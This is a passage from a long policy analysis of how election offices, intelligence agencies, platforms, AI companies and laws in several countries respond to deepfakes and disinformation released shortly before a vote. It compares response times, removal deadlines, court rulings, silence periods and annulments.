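On 25 October 2024, the day after the fake video of torn-up Trump ballots appeared, three US agencies attributed it to Russia. They were the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which helps states protect their elections. In a joint statement (ODNI, 2024), they cited intelligence and the methods of earlier Russian operations, and said that local officials had already debunked the video.

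A week later, on 31 October, a video appeared in which supposed Haitian immigrants said they had voted illegally in several Georgia counties. Georgia's secretary of state called it false that evening, and the three agencies attributed it to Russia the next day in a statement from ODNI (2024).

In both cases, the local answer came first, and only it showed that the claim was false. Knowing that Russians made a video doesn't show whether its contents are true, because foreign operations also spread genuine documents. But attribution gives reporters a reason to distrust similar videos later, and gives platforms grounds to remove accounts for misrepresenting who runs them.

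Attribution matters more when no office has the facts needed to check a claim. The 1 November statement also attributed to Russia a video accusing someone associated with the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer. No election office could have disproved that accusation from its records. The agencies called it false but published no evidence, so voters had to decide whether to trust them.

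Officials can also take longer to attribute such accusations. In mid-October 2024, a fake video accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, of sexually abusing a former student. About a week later, intelligence officials told reporters that Russians had made it.

### Closures in 2025 and the 2026 midterms

The US government closed or cut back most of the offices behind this work in 2025. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The same month, the Department of Homeland Security put on leave CISA staff who had worked on election misinformation, and soon stopped funding a network through which election offices shared warnings. The State Department shut its office for countering foreign disinformation in April. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign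 Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence operations.

The administration said these bodies had duplicated one another's work or helped to censor Americans. Critics replied that the administration was removing defences against foreign governments. *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix, 2026) describes the critics' view that the changes undermined an agency key to protecting elections.

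In previous federal elections since 2018, CISA ran a war room to exchange information with state and local officials, and updated reporters every few hours. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the agency would be "largely absent" on election day in 2026. The Associated Press asked CISA about the false videos of James Talarico and Sherrod Brown but got no reply. MPR News published its report eight days after the Talarico videos appeared, and the report's attribution to Russia came from Darren Linvill at Clemson University.

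Academics and private companies had therefore taken over much of the public attribution. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, a former director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, credits the company Graphika and other independent researchers with linking the Talarico video to Storm-1516 (Council on Foreign Relations). These researchers can compare a video with earlier ones and trace the accounts that shared it, but they can't intercept the operators' messages and have no established way to alert every county.

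The eight-day response in 2026 is better compared with the government's response to the accusation against Walz, which took about a week, than with the one-day answer to the Pennsylvania ballot video. The exchange of warnings has declined more clearly than the speed of response. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October officials and others described weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. *I don’t trust you* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that Democratic election officials criticised Homeland Security leaders for giving them too little support. A county clerk who distrusts the agency may not report a suspicious video to it, so others would take longer to notice the video.

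Some false claims did not need a federal answer. On election day, equipment problems in New York and Florida led to unfounded claims that Democrats were interfering with the vote (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims*). The problems were real, and local officials were best placed to respond because they knew what had gone wrong.

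### Canada's threshold for speaking

In 2019, Canada adopted a protocol that settles in advance who may make an announcement about a critical election incident during a campaign and what would justify one. The decision belongs to five senior civil servants rather than to ministers who are seeking re-election. Under the Government of Canada's *Cabinet Directive on the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*, the five are the clerk of the Privy Council, the prime minister's national security adviser, and the deputy ministers of justice, public safety and foreign affairs.

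Security agencies brief the panel throughout the campaign. The panel considers how far an incident undermines a free and fair election, whether it could damage the election's credibility, and how confident officials are in the intelligence (Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions*). Several small incidents can together justify an announcement. The National Observer reports that the test is an incident's effect on the election, so proof of a foreign sender isn't essential. The panel can therefore make an announcement without waiting for investigators, who may need weeks to find out who made a fake.

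If the panel decides to make a public announcement, it first informs the prime minister, the other major party leaders and Elections Canada. Telling rival parties at the same time makes the announcement harder to dismiss as a government trick, but it adds a step before the public hears it.

The threshold for a public announcement is deliberately high. An official told reporters in 2019 that intervening 20 or 30 times would itself disrupt an election, according to CJME. The panel must also be unanimous, and an official said at a briefing covered by HuffPost Canada that it makes no announcement without agreement.

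Unanimity protects against false alarms at the cost of missing real threats. Suppose each of the five members would recognise a serious threat 90% of the time, and would wrongly support an announcement about a harmless incident 20% of the time. If they judged independently, the two voting rules would give these results:

| Rule | Announces a serious threat | Announces a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
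| All five must agree | 59% | 0.03% |
| Three of five must agree | 99% | 6% |

Real panel members discuss the evidence and influence one another, so the actual gap is probably smaller. But the example shows why a body designed to avoid mistakes may rarely make an announcement. The Canadian panel made none in the 2019, 2021 or 2025 elections.

Canadian officials have dealt with lesser incidents in other ways. A public inquiry later heard that they had asked Facebook to remove a false article about Justin Trudeau during the 2019 campaign, and that Facebook did so. In 2025, the task force of security agencies that briefs the panel held regular press conferences. On 7 April, three weeks before the vote, it disclosed that an account it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had run a campaign about Mark Carney on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. The activity had peaked on 10 and 25 March.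 The disclosure came 13 days after the second peak, which was early enough for this election, but the same delay after a fake released on the last weekend would run past the vote.

### France and Taiwan

France separates finding an operation from answering its claims. Viginum, an agency created in 2021 under the prime minister's office, searches public data for foreign campaigns that spread misleading content through fake or automated accounts. Its most detailed reports come too late to counter the operations they describe, but they can help reporters recognise the next one on its first day. A May 2025 report on Storm-1516, for example, examined 77 operations dating back to August 2023. The foreign ministry opened an X account called French Response in September 2025 to reply quickly.

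Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's minister responsible for digital policy, described a "2-2-2" rule under which ministries aim to answer a false rumour within 20 minutes, in no more than 200 characters and with two images. In early 2020, for example, shoppers were buying up toilet paper because of a rumour that mask factories were using the same raw material. The government replied that the two products use different materials, with a cartoon of the premier's backside and the message that everybody has only one.

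Tang said that the panic buying soon stopped, but it might have stopped anyway. The simulation in which more corrections went with more buying is another reason for caution. The 20-minute target also suits claims about a ministry's own work. Officials who know where the country's paper comes from can reply immediately, but no ministry could find out in 20 minutes whether a candidate had made a private promise to a developer.

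### Platforms and the EU's rapid response system

Platforms can reach the people who saw a false post most directly, because they know which accounts viewed it, but they have sometimes used this information very late. In January 2018, 14 months after the 2016 US election, Twitter began notifying users who had followed or interacted with accounts run by a Russian propaganda organisation during that election. It eventually notified about 1.4 million people.

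The European Union's rapid response system is meant to help the right person at a platform notice a problem sooner. It is part of a voluntary code on disinformation, whose members include platforms, fact-checkers and civil society groups. Around an election, the fact-checkers and other groups can send urgent reports about posts, accounts or trends directly to the participating platforms. Each platform then decides what to do under its own rules.

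The system was in use for the European Parliament elections of June 2024 and for several later national elections. It replaces a general complaint form with a known contact, which should save time when a fact-checker discovers a fake outside working hours. But the reports don't oblige a platform to remove anything, and X left the code in 2023. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how quickly platforms act on these reports and on ordinary complaints.

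Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with notes written by users. Under the old programme, Facebook and Instagram attached outside fact-checkers' findings to false posts, showed those posts to fewer people and found copies automatically. The fact-checkers could be slow and covered few claims, but a single professional could trigger a label, whereas a user-written note first needs agreement from people who usually disagree. That requirement adds a delay when a fake is released in the final weekend before an election.

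A claim can also keep spreading on other platforms after one platform removes the post. Zeve Sanderson and colleagues studied Donald Trump's tweets around the 2020 election and found that messages Twitter had blocked spread more widely on other platforms than those it had only labelled or left alone. Twitter probably blocked the most striking messages, so the study doesn't show that blocking caused the extra spread.

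### The AI companies' election teams

Before the 2026 midterms, OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center, which brought its safety and policy teams together until all the votes were counted (WPXI, *Election 2026*, 2026). Anthropic also set up an election team. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, calls this an old playbook, and Facebook had opened a similar center for the 2018 midterms.

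An AI company's war room mostly monitors the company's own products. OpenAI's war room aimed to stop people from breaking the company's rules and its models from misbehaving, as Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*. The company can close an account that is making fake ballots, and may detect the operation before it posts anything, but it can't take down a video on X.

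OpenAI also previewed a public tool that checks whether an image came from its generators (OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026)). A reporter can use such a tool without waiting for the company to reply, although only a positive result is informative. On YouTube, candidates and journalists can ask Google to remove AI imagery of themselves (Google's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*), but someone has to find the video first, which adds to the delay.

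None of these announcements gives a response time. A useful announcement would state how long the company took to investigate a file after an election office sent it, and what share of files it could identify.

Many election offices wouldn't know whom to contact at an AI company. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* reports that the policy analyst Isabel Linzer found a sizable communication gap between AI companies and election officials (Bode and Groome 2026). Representatives Michael Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, had urged federal agencies to work more closely with the companies before the midterms (Lawler and Gottheimer).

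Almost 24 hours after the Talarico video appeared, the chatbots Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated its false accusation when testers from NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked about it. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, did the same and cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. Brandt attributes these answers to the lack of any authoritative rebuttal at that stage, and wants chatbots to indicate when they have little reliable information.

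An early statement from a campaign or an election office could therefore inform the people who read it and give chatbots something accurate to repeat. The benefit through chatbots may be modest. Bode and Groome cite a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, though that figure may miss people who read an AI summary while searching.

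### When an announcement could do harm

Answering an obscure claim can give it a new audience, as with the decoys in Operation Overload. Suppose a correction convinces two thirds of the people who have heard a false claim, as in the invented city, but leaves a lasting suspicion in 1% of those who hear of the claim only from the correction. The correction then does more good than harm if at least 1.5% of its audience would have heard the claim anyway. If it leaves 5% of that second group suspicious, the threshold rises to 7%.

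About 60% of the newspaper's readers in the invented city had heard the recording, so publishing was clearly right by either standard. The decision is harder in the first hours, when a fake has a few hundred views and nobody knows whether an influential account will share it. An office can prepare its answer then, give it to reporters who ask, and wait to publish until the claim starts to spread. The Government of Canada's *Critical Election Incident Public Protocol* provides for telling the target of an attack without telling the public, so a candidate could start gathering evidence in the meantime.

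A hurried judgement can also be wrong. On 14 October 2020, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president. Twitter blocked links to the story for about two days, and Facebook limited the story's spread while waiting for a fact-check. On 19 October, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the story had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", though they said they had no evidence of Russian involvement. In 2022, the *Washington Post* reported that experts had authenticated thousands of the emails.

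Former officials and private companies made this mistake, so no government protocol failed. But a mistake like this just before a vote is as hard to undo as a successful fake. This one also gave later critics of official work on disinformation their best example, and probably made the 2025 closures easier for the administration to defend.

Officials can reduce this risk by announcing only what they have established. A county can say within an hour that the ballots in a video aren't its own, without guessing who made the video. Intelligence agencies can name the operator the next day. If the three agencies had insisted on a joint answer to the Pennsylvania video, voters would have waited about a day for a fact the county already knew.

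Even an accurate announcement can look partisan, because most fakes hurt one side. A spokesperson whom the likely believers trust may help. Carey and colleagues found that statements by Republican officials worked especially well on Republicans. The Record's *Russia behind latest election disinformation video, US intel agencies say* reports that the Georgia official who refuted the video about Haitian voters was a Republican, although the video supported a claim popular among Republicans.

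A government can also make a false announcement. Before the 2026 midterms, leading Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees prepared for the possibility that Donald Trump would allege foreign interference to discredit unfavourable results. They wanted senior intelligence officials to be immediately reachable if he did, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026). A panel like Canada's offers some protection because no single politician can make the announcement, but its members still work for the government. Independent researchers can provide another check by testing official attributions against public evidence.

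### Which arrangements are known to save time

The table lists the publicly known response times. Each runs from the claim's first appearance unless otherwise noted.

| Answer | Time taken | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Bucks County election board, 2024 | Within hours | The ballots were fake |
| US agencies on the same video | About a day | Russians made it |
| Georgia's secretary of state, 2024 | Same day | The voting claims were false |
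| US officials on the Walz accusation, 2024 | About a week | Russians made it |
| Canadian task force on WeChat, 2025 | 13 days after the second peak | An account linked to the Chinese Communist Party was responsible |
| Taiwan's "2-2-2" rule | 20 minutes (a target) | Facts the ministry already holds |

The quickest answers came from offices that only had to consult their own records. But these times come from a few well-known cases, and nobody can say how long the same offices would have taken without a protocol or a war room. No one has measured how these arrangements affect the correction delay.

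There is still a strong case for contact lists and prewritten statements, because they save time on looking up phone numbers and drafting. The benefit of a panel or a threshold is less certain. Agreeing on the rules beforehand saves argument later, but a panel that must be unanimous may take longer to decide than one official.

Election offices could measure much of this in exercises. Arizona has run one in which officials faced AI-generated threats and were encouraged to prepare rapid-response plans and practise checking for impersonators (Brennan Center's *A Case Study from Arizona*). Participants said it was useful, but that doesn't show that it made them faster. Organisers could give a randomly chosen half of the counties a contact list and prepared statements, send every county the same fake at the same moment, and time how long each took to publish an accurate answer. They should also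 include some genuine recordings, so that a county couldn't do well by quickly denying everything.

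## Laws that set deadlines, bans and silence periods

A law helps voters against a fake released late in a campaign only if it works before they vote, even when the authorities can't identify or reach the person responsible. Most laws on election deepfakes don't meet these conditions because they rely on punishing whoever made or shared the fake. That person may be anonymous or abroad, and a prosecution takes months.

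| Type of law | What it changes | Acts before the deadline? | Works against an anonymous or foreign source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban near an election | Whether anyone releases the fake | By deterrence only | Rarely |
| Removal deadline | How far it spreads | Yes, if somebody reports it early | Yes, because the platform must act |
| Fast court | How far it spreads | Sometimes | Yes, if the order binds a platform |
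| Labelling duty | How long checking takes | Yes, if the label survives copying | Rarely |
| Silence period | Late campaigning and late replies | Yes | No |
| Right to change an early vote | The deadline | Yes | Yes |
| Annulment | The deadline, after the vote | No, but it can undo the result | Yes |

### Bans tied to the calendar

South Korea bans campaigning with realistic AI-generated deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, even if they are labeled, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The ban took effect in January 2024, and offenders face up to seven years in prison. The election commission found 388 violations before the April 2024 parliamentary election and mostly responded by asking for the posts to be deleted. That count doesn't show how quickly the posts came down.

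No US federal law specifically regulates AI-generated political advertisements. Four states prohibit some uses of deepfakes in these advertisements and 27 more require disclosure, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender (2026)). Texas bans deceptive deepfake videos in the last 30 days before an election, and Minnesota's ban covers 90 days. A California law covered 120 days (The Washington Times (2025)).

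The false videos about James Talarico appeared 14 days before the vote, well within the Texas period. But researchers attributed them to a Russian operation, whose staff have little reason to fear a Texas prosecutor. A ban is more likely to deter a local campaign or consultant, such as the one who commissioned the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. Even in his case, the Federal Communications Commission took eight months to issue a fine.

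Montana's ban shows how slowly officials can act even when the sender is known. In spring 2026, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include pride flags and preferred pronouns. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* dates the first listed complaint to 20 April. On 20 August, the state's election regulator announced he would dismiss all three complaints because the flyers were satire, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from the committee's lawyers. This was 11 weeks after the state's primary.

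Singapore's ban, passed in October 2024, works better against unknown senders because officials can order platforms to remove a fake. The ban applies from the formal calling of an election until the polls close, and covers realistic fakes of candidates, whether flattering or harmful. A platform that disobeys an order can be fined up to S$1 million. However, the ban exempts private messages between individuals, and the fake recording of Michal Šimečka seems to have spread largely through messaging channels.

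Brazil's electoral court had already prohibited deepfakes in campaigns, and for the 2026 elections it added a ban aimed at late releases. The ban covers new AI-generated content depicting candidates or other public figures, even if labelled, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. A platform therefore only has to determine whether AI made a clip, not whether the clip is misleading, which can save hours if the file carries a watermark. If a sound recording has no watermark, experts may be unable to determine whether AI made it. The ban also doesn't cover a real video with a false caption.

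### Removal deadlines measured in hours

A law that sets a removal deadline applies to the platform, so nobody has to identify the forger first. An order under such a law is binding, unlike a report in the EU's voluntary rapid response system.

India has one of the shortest deadlines. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order, down from 36. When people complain that someone has impersonated them, including with a doctored image, the platform has two hours. These rules aren't limited to elections.

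Just before the presidential run-off of October 2022, Brazil's electoral court gave platforms two hours to obey a removal order, or one hour close to the vote, with fines for each additional hour. The court's president could also extend an order to identical copies without a new case, which saves time when users keep reposting a fake.

California's AB 2655 gave platforms 72 hours to act on a user's report. If the campaign volunteer in the invented city had reported the recording at 1 a.m. on Saturday, the platform could have waited until 1 a.m. on Tuesday, 29 hours after the polls closed.

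The next table shows how much of a post's spread each deadline could prevent if platforms use all the time they have and the rate of reposting halves every 6.25 hours, the average that Arora and colleagues cite.

| Time allowed for removal | Reposts still to come, if the clock starts at release | Reposts still to come, if it starts 12 hours later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (Brazil, close to the 2022 vote) | 90% | 24% |
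| 3 hours (India since 2026) | 72% | 19% |
| 36 hours (India before 2026) | 2% | 0.5% |
| 72 hours (California) | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Once the deadline for complying with an order is down to a few hours, the time taken to issue the order matters more. Cutting the deadline from three hours to one saves little time if a court or ministry needs half a day to issue the order.

A platform with three hours to act can't investigate much. If the law punishes it for leaving a fake online but not for deleting a genuine recording, it will probably delete anything doubtful. A guilty politician could then report a real recording as a deepfake and keep it offline until after the vote, a stronger form of the liar's dividend. Indian officials can also issue removal orders themselves, so a government could have its critics' posts taken down just as quickly.

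### What American courts have struck down

The best-known American case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls posted a parody video that used an AI-generated voice to make Kamala Harris call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such videos should be illegal and signed two bills in September. AB 2839 let recipients of a deceptive election deepfake sue anyone who spread it, and AB 2655 set the removal deadline for platforms. Kohls sued within minutes, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers.

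Judge John Mendez ruled against both laws in August 2025, on different grounds. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) rejected AB 2839 under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it penalised fakes that might harm a candidate but not fakes that might help one. He also found it too vague, because the same fake can offend some voters and please others. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position.

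AB 2655 failed in court because of Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video site Rumble, and leaves their free-speech claims undecided. California appealed, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, but the appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

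Minnesota's ban is still in force, mainly because no court has ruled on whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to knowingly spread a realistic deepfake within 90 days of an election, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks it can lose their nomination or office. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the law in September 2024. Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, upheld a lower court's refusal to suspend it during the case, because Franson, who had voted for the law, had waited 16 months to ask.

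X sued Minnesota separately. In July 2025, the court paused X's constitutional claims but let it pursue its argument under Section 230 (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025)). In December, the court ruled that X had not shown a sufficient stake to sue because it had not shown that it spread deepfakes knowingly or to influence an election (quoted in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, Eric Goldman's blog). If X's ordinary hosting doesn't break the law, Minnesota can prosecute a user who posts a fake shortly before an election but can't easily make X remove it.

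Federal judges blocked or limited two more state laws in 2026. In January, one struck down Hawaii's Act 191, which covered advertisements likely to harm a candidate or change how people vote, unless they carried a disclaimer (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026)). In September, another federal judge stopped Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against the committee that sent the flyers (Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*).

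| State law | Status in late 2026 | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Blocked for the people and outlets that sued | Free speech, vagueness |
| California AB 2655 | Blocked for X and Rumble, under appeal | Section 230 |
| Minnesota's 90-day ban | In force | No ruling on constitutionality |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Struck down | Free speech |
| Montana SB 25 | Blocked for the plaintiffs while the case continues | Free speech |

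### Whether a reply can arrive in time

Mendez accepted that deepfakes endanger elections and that California had a compelling interest in addressing them. But American courts strike down a law that restricts political speech because of its content if a less restrictive measure would work. The usual alternative is counter-speech, which means answering a false claim instead of banning it.

California's expert said that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract them. An expert for the plaintiffs replied that Community Notes and Grok were already "scalable solutions". Mendez concluded that California had provided no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail.

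The evidence on both tools supports California's case more than the ruling suggests, because notes usually appear after most of the sharing has happened and Grok is unreliable about breaking news. But California also had to show that its law would work better, and a lawsuit for damages takes far longer than a note does to appear.

Minnesota made the same argument about speed. One of its experts, Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, submitted a statement that counter-speech was not enough, but the statement cited articles that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge excluded it (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024)).

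The free-speech objection holds even if counter-speech is slow. Officials who want to suppress a suspected fake have as little time as fact-checkers do, and they may be wrong. In a case like the Hunter Biden emails, a law that allowed removal on suspicion could keep true information from voters until after the election.

California argued that lies of this kind cause "specific tangible harms" and so don't deserve protection (Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). That argument is most convincing for a narrow law. Mendez himself suggested limiting the ban to demonstrable falsehoods about the time, place or manner of voting, or to lies that actually interfere with voters. An election office can check such claims within minutes, so the risk of suppressing the truth is small. But such a law would not have covered the Šimečka recording or the Talarico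 videos. Defamation law might cover both, but it compensates the victim only long after the vote.

### Courts that rule within days

In the three months before a national election, a French law of December 2018 lets a candidate, party or prosecutor ask a judge to stop false claims from spreading online. The judge must rule within 48 hours. The order can bind a platform, so the judge doesn't need to know who the forger is.

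Even a 48-hour limit for a judge's ruling can be too long. The Macron leaks began about 47 hours before the last polling stations closed, so even if somebody had filed a request immediately, a judge who took the full 48 hours would have ruled about an hour after voting ended.

The conditions are also strict. The claim must be spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means, which excludes a recording that people forward by hand. France's Constitutional Council added that the claim's falsity and the risk to the vote must be obvious. This protects free speech but excludes the hard cases, because a judge, like a reporter, can't question an unreachable developer in two days.

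Two left-wing politicians made the first known request, as a test of the law, before the European elections of May 2019. They asked a Paris court to make Twitter remove a post in which the interior minister said that protesters had attacked a hospital. The judge refused because the minister had exaggerated a real event and nobody had shown that the post was spreading artificially. Politicians have rarely used the procedure since.

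Polish courts have even less time, with only 24 hours to decide whether a piece of campaign material is false. They can order a correction as well as a ban, which is an advantage because a correction can reach people who have already heard the claim.

### Labelling duties

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI generators must put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to give providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

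The duty on providers is more useful against a late fake because the file is already marked when the forger releases it, although a careful forger can still avoid or remove the mark. The duty to disclose depends on the deceiver's honesty, and the act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

Labels also disappear when people share a file. Kohls had promptly and accurately labelled the Harris video as parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without saying so, and Franson shared Musk's post. Many viewers never saw the original label. Colloton recounts evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator found the video realistic.

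American disclosure laws mostly affect campaigns that identify themselves, since an anonymous forger would leave out an AI notice even where the law requires one. In Michigan, a group included a written and spoken notice in its advertisement about the Democratic Senate candidate. In Georgia, where the law doesn't require a notice, another group ran fake scenes of Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments and included no notice.

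### Silence periods that stop the reply

Many countries restrict campaigning just before a vote. These silence periods give voters time to think and prevent last-minute accusations by known candidates, but they can also keep the victim of an anonymous accusation from responding. The Slovak recording, for example, appeared during a two-day silence that limited what the media could report.

In France, the official campaign ended at midnight on the Friday of the Macron leaks. Macron's team published a denial a few minutes before the deadline. If the leak had started two hours later, the team would have had to break the rules or say nothing while anonymous accounts abroad kept posting.

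In the invented city, a silence period starting on Saturday morning could have made both the candidate's denial and the newspaper's article illegal. The recording was already out, so the law would have protected the forger's claim from correction.

Alabama banned campaigning on election day, partly to protect voters from accusations that nobody had time to answer, and charged a newspaper editor over an editorial. In *Mills v. Alabama* (1966), the US Supreme Court struck down the ban as applied to the editorial. The court pointed out that people could still make accusations the day before the election, and that the ban then made it a crime to answer them on election day, the only day when an answer could help.

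Some countries reduce the damage by limiting or relaxing the silence:

- Brazil bans political broadcasts in the last 48 hours, but its electoral court can order a reply during that time if the attack came too late for an ordinary one. The court approves the wording beforehand, so that the reply doesn't become a new attack.
- Australia's blackout covers only election advertising on radio and television. Candidates can still answer in interviews, in news reports and online.
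- France forbids candidates to raise a new controversy when their opponents no longer have time to respond. This rule targets late release directly, but it applies only to candidates.

Brazil's exception allows a reply during the silence period, but the court needs time to approve it. A simpler rule would let election offices and newspapers publish corrections throughout the period, and let candidates answer any claim that first appeared during it or shortly before.

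### Letting people change an early vote

Some countries let voters replace a ballot they have already cast, which gives early voters a later deadline for their final choice. In Sweden, people who voted early can cancel that vote by casting a new one at their own polling station on election day. Estonians can vote online as often as they like during the early period, and since 2021 they have also been able to replace an online vote with a paper one on election day. Estonia allows this mainly to protect people from coercion.

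If the law let early voters in the invented city replace their ballots until the polls closed, the window for Saturday's early voter would lengthen from 16 hours to 48, and the newspaper's correction would arrive in time. This would work no matter who made the recording, and no official would have to judge whether the recording was true.

Letting early voters change their vote probably helps only modestly, because they have to see the correction, believe it and make a second trip. Election offices also have to keep each early ballot linked to its voter until polling day, usually in a sealed envelope, which can delay counting.

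A right to change a vote already cast could also help a deceiver. A fake released on the eve of the 2026 midterms could no longer influence the millions of Americans who had already voted. If they could have changed their votes, some might have done so because of the fake. This right is therefore most useful against false claims released early enough for a correction to reach voters before voting ends, and it could make a last-minute fake slightly more dangerous.

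### Annulling an election

Rerunning an election can provide a remedy when deception is discovered too late to correct before the vote. Romania used this remedy in 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been polling in single figures, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November with 23% of the vote. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence reports describing a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, including about 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the last two weeks before the vote. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

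Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, then annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off and after voting abroad had begun. The problem was hidden promotion and funding rather than a single false claim that someone could have corrected.

The annulment discarded more than nine million votes, and the country had to pay for another election. The rerun began on 4 May 2025, more than five months after the original vote. In the meantime, the outgoing president stayed in office past the end of his term and then resigned under pressure, and officials barred Georgescu from running again. People protested, and many of his supporters saw the decision as theft of their votes. Nicușor Dan, a pro-European centrist, won the second round with about 54%.

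The evidence looked less straightforward after the annulment. In late December, the investigative site Snoop reported that tax officials had traced one of the suspicious influencer campaigns to money from the National Liberal Party, a mainstream governing party. In January, the Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, warned that a court shouldn't annul an election on classified intelligence alone, because the public can't check it.

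A smaller British case was easier to judge. In 2010, a court annulled Phil Woolas's election to Parliament, which he had won by 103 votes, because he had knowingly made false statements about an opponent's character in leaflets. The judges knew who had published the leaflets, and British law did not require them to show that the leaflets had changed the result. Only his constituency had to vote again, eight months after the first vote.

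Neither condition usually holds for an anonymous fake. If the winner had nothing to do with it, annulment punishes voters and an innocent candidate. Requiring proof that the fake changed the result would protect them, but researchers can seldom measure such an effect. A court could at least compare the winning margin with the number of people the fake reached. Woolas won by 103 votes, and a leaflet could easily have made that difference. The Slovak recording would have had to switch about 74,000 votes to change the result.

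A low threshold for annulment would also give deceivers a way to try to overturn an election. A foreign government that expected its preferred candidate to lose could run a clumsy campaign for the likely winner, let investigators find it and hope that a court cancels the vote.
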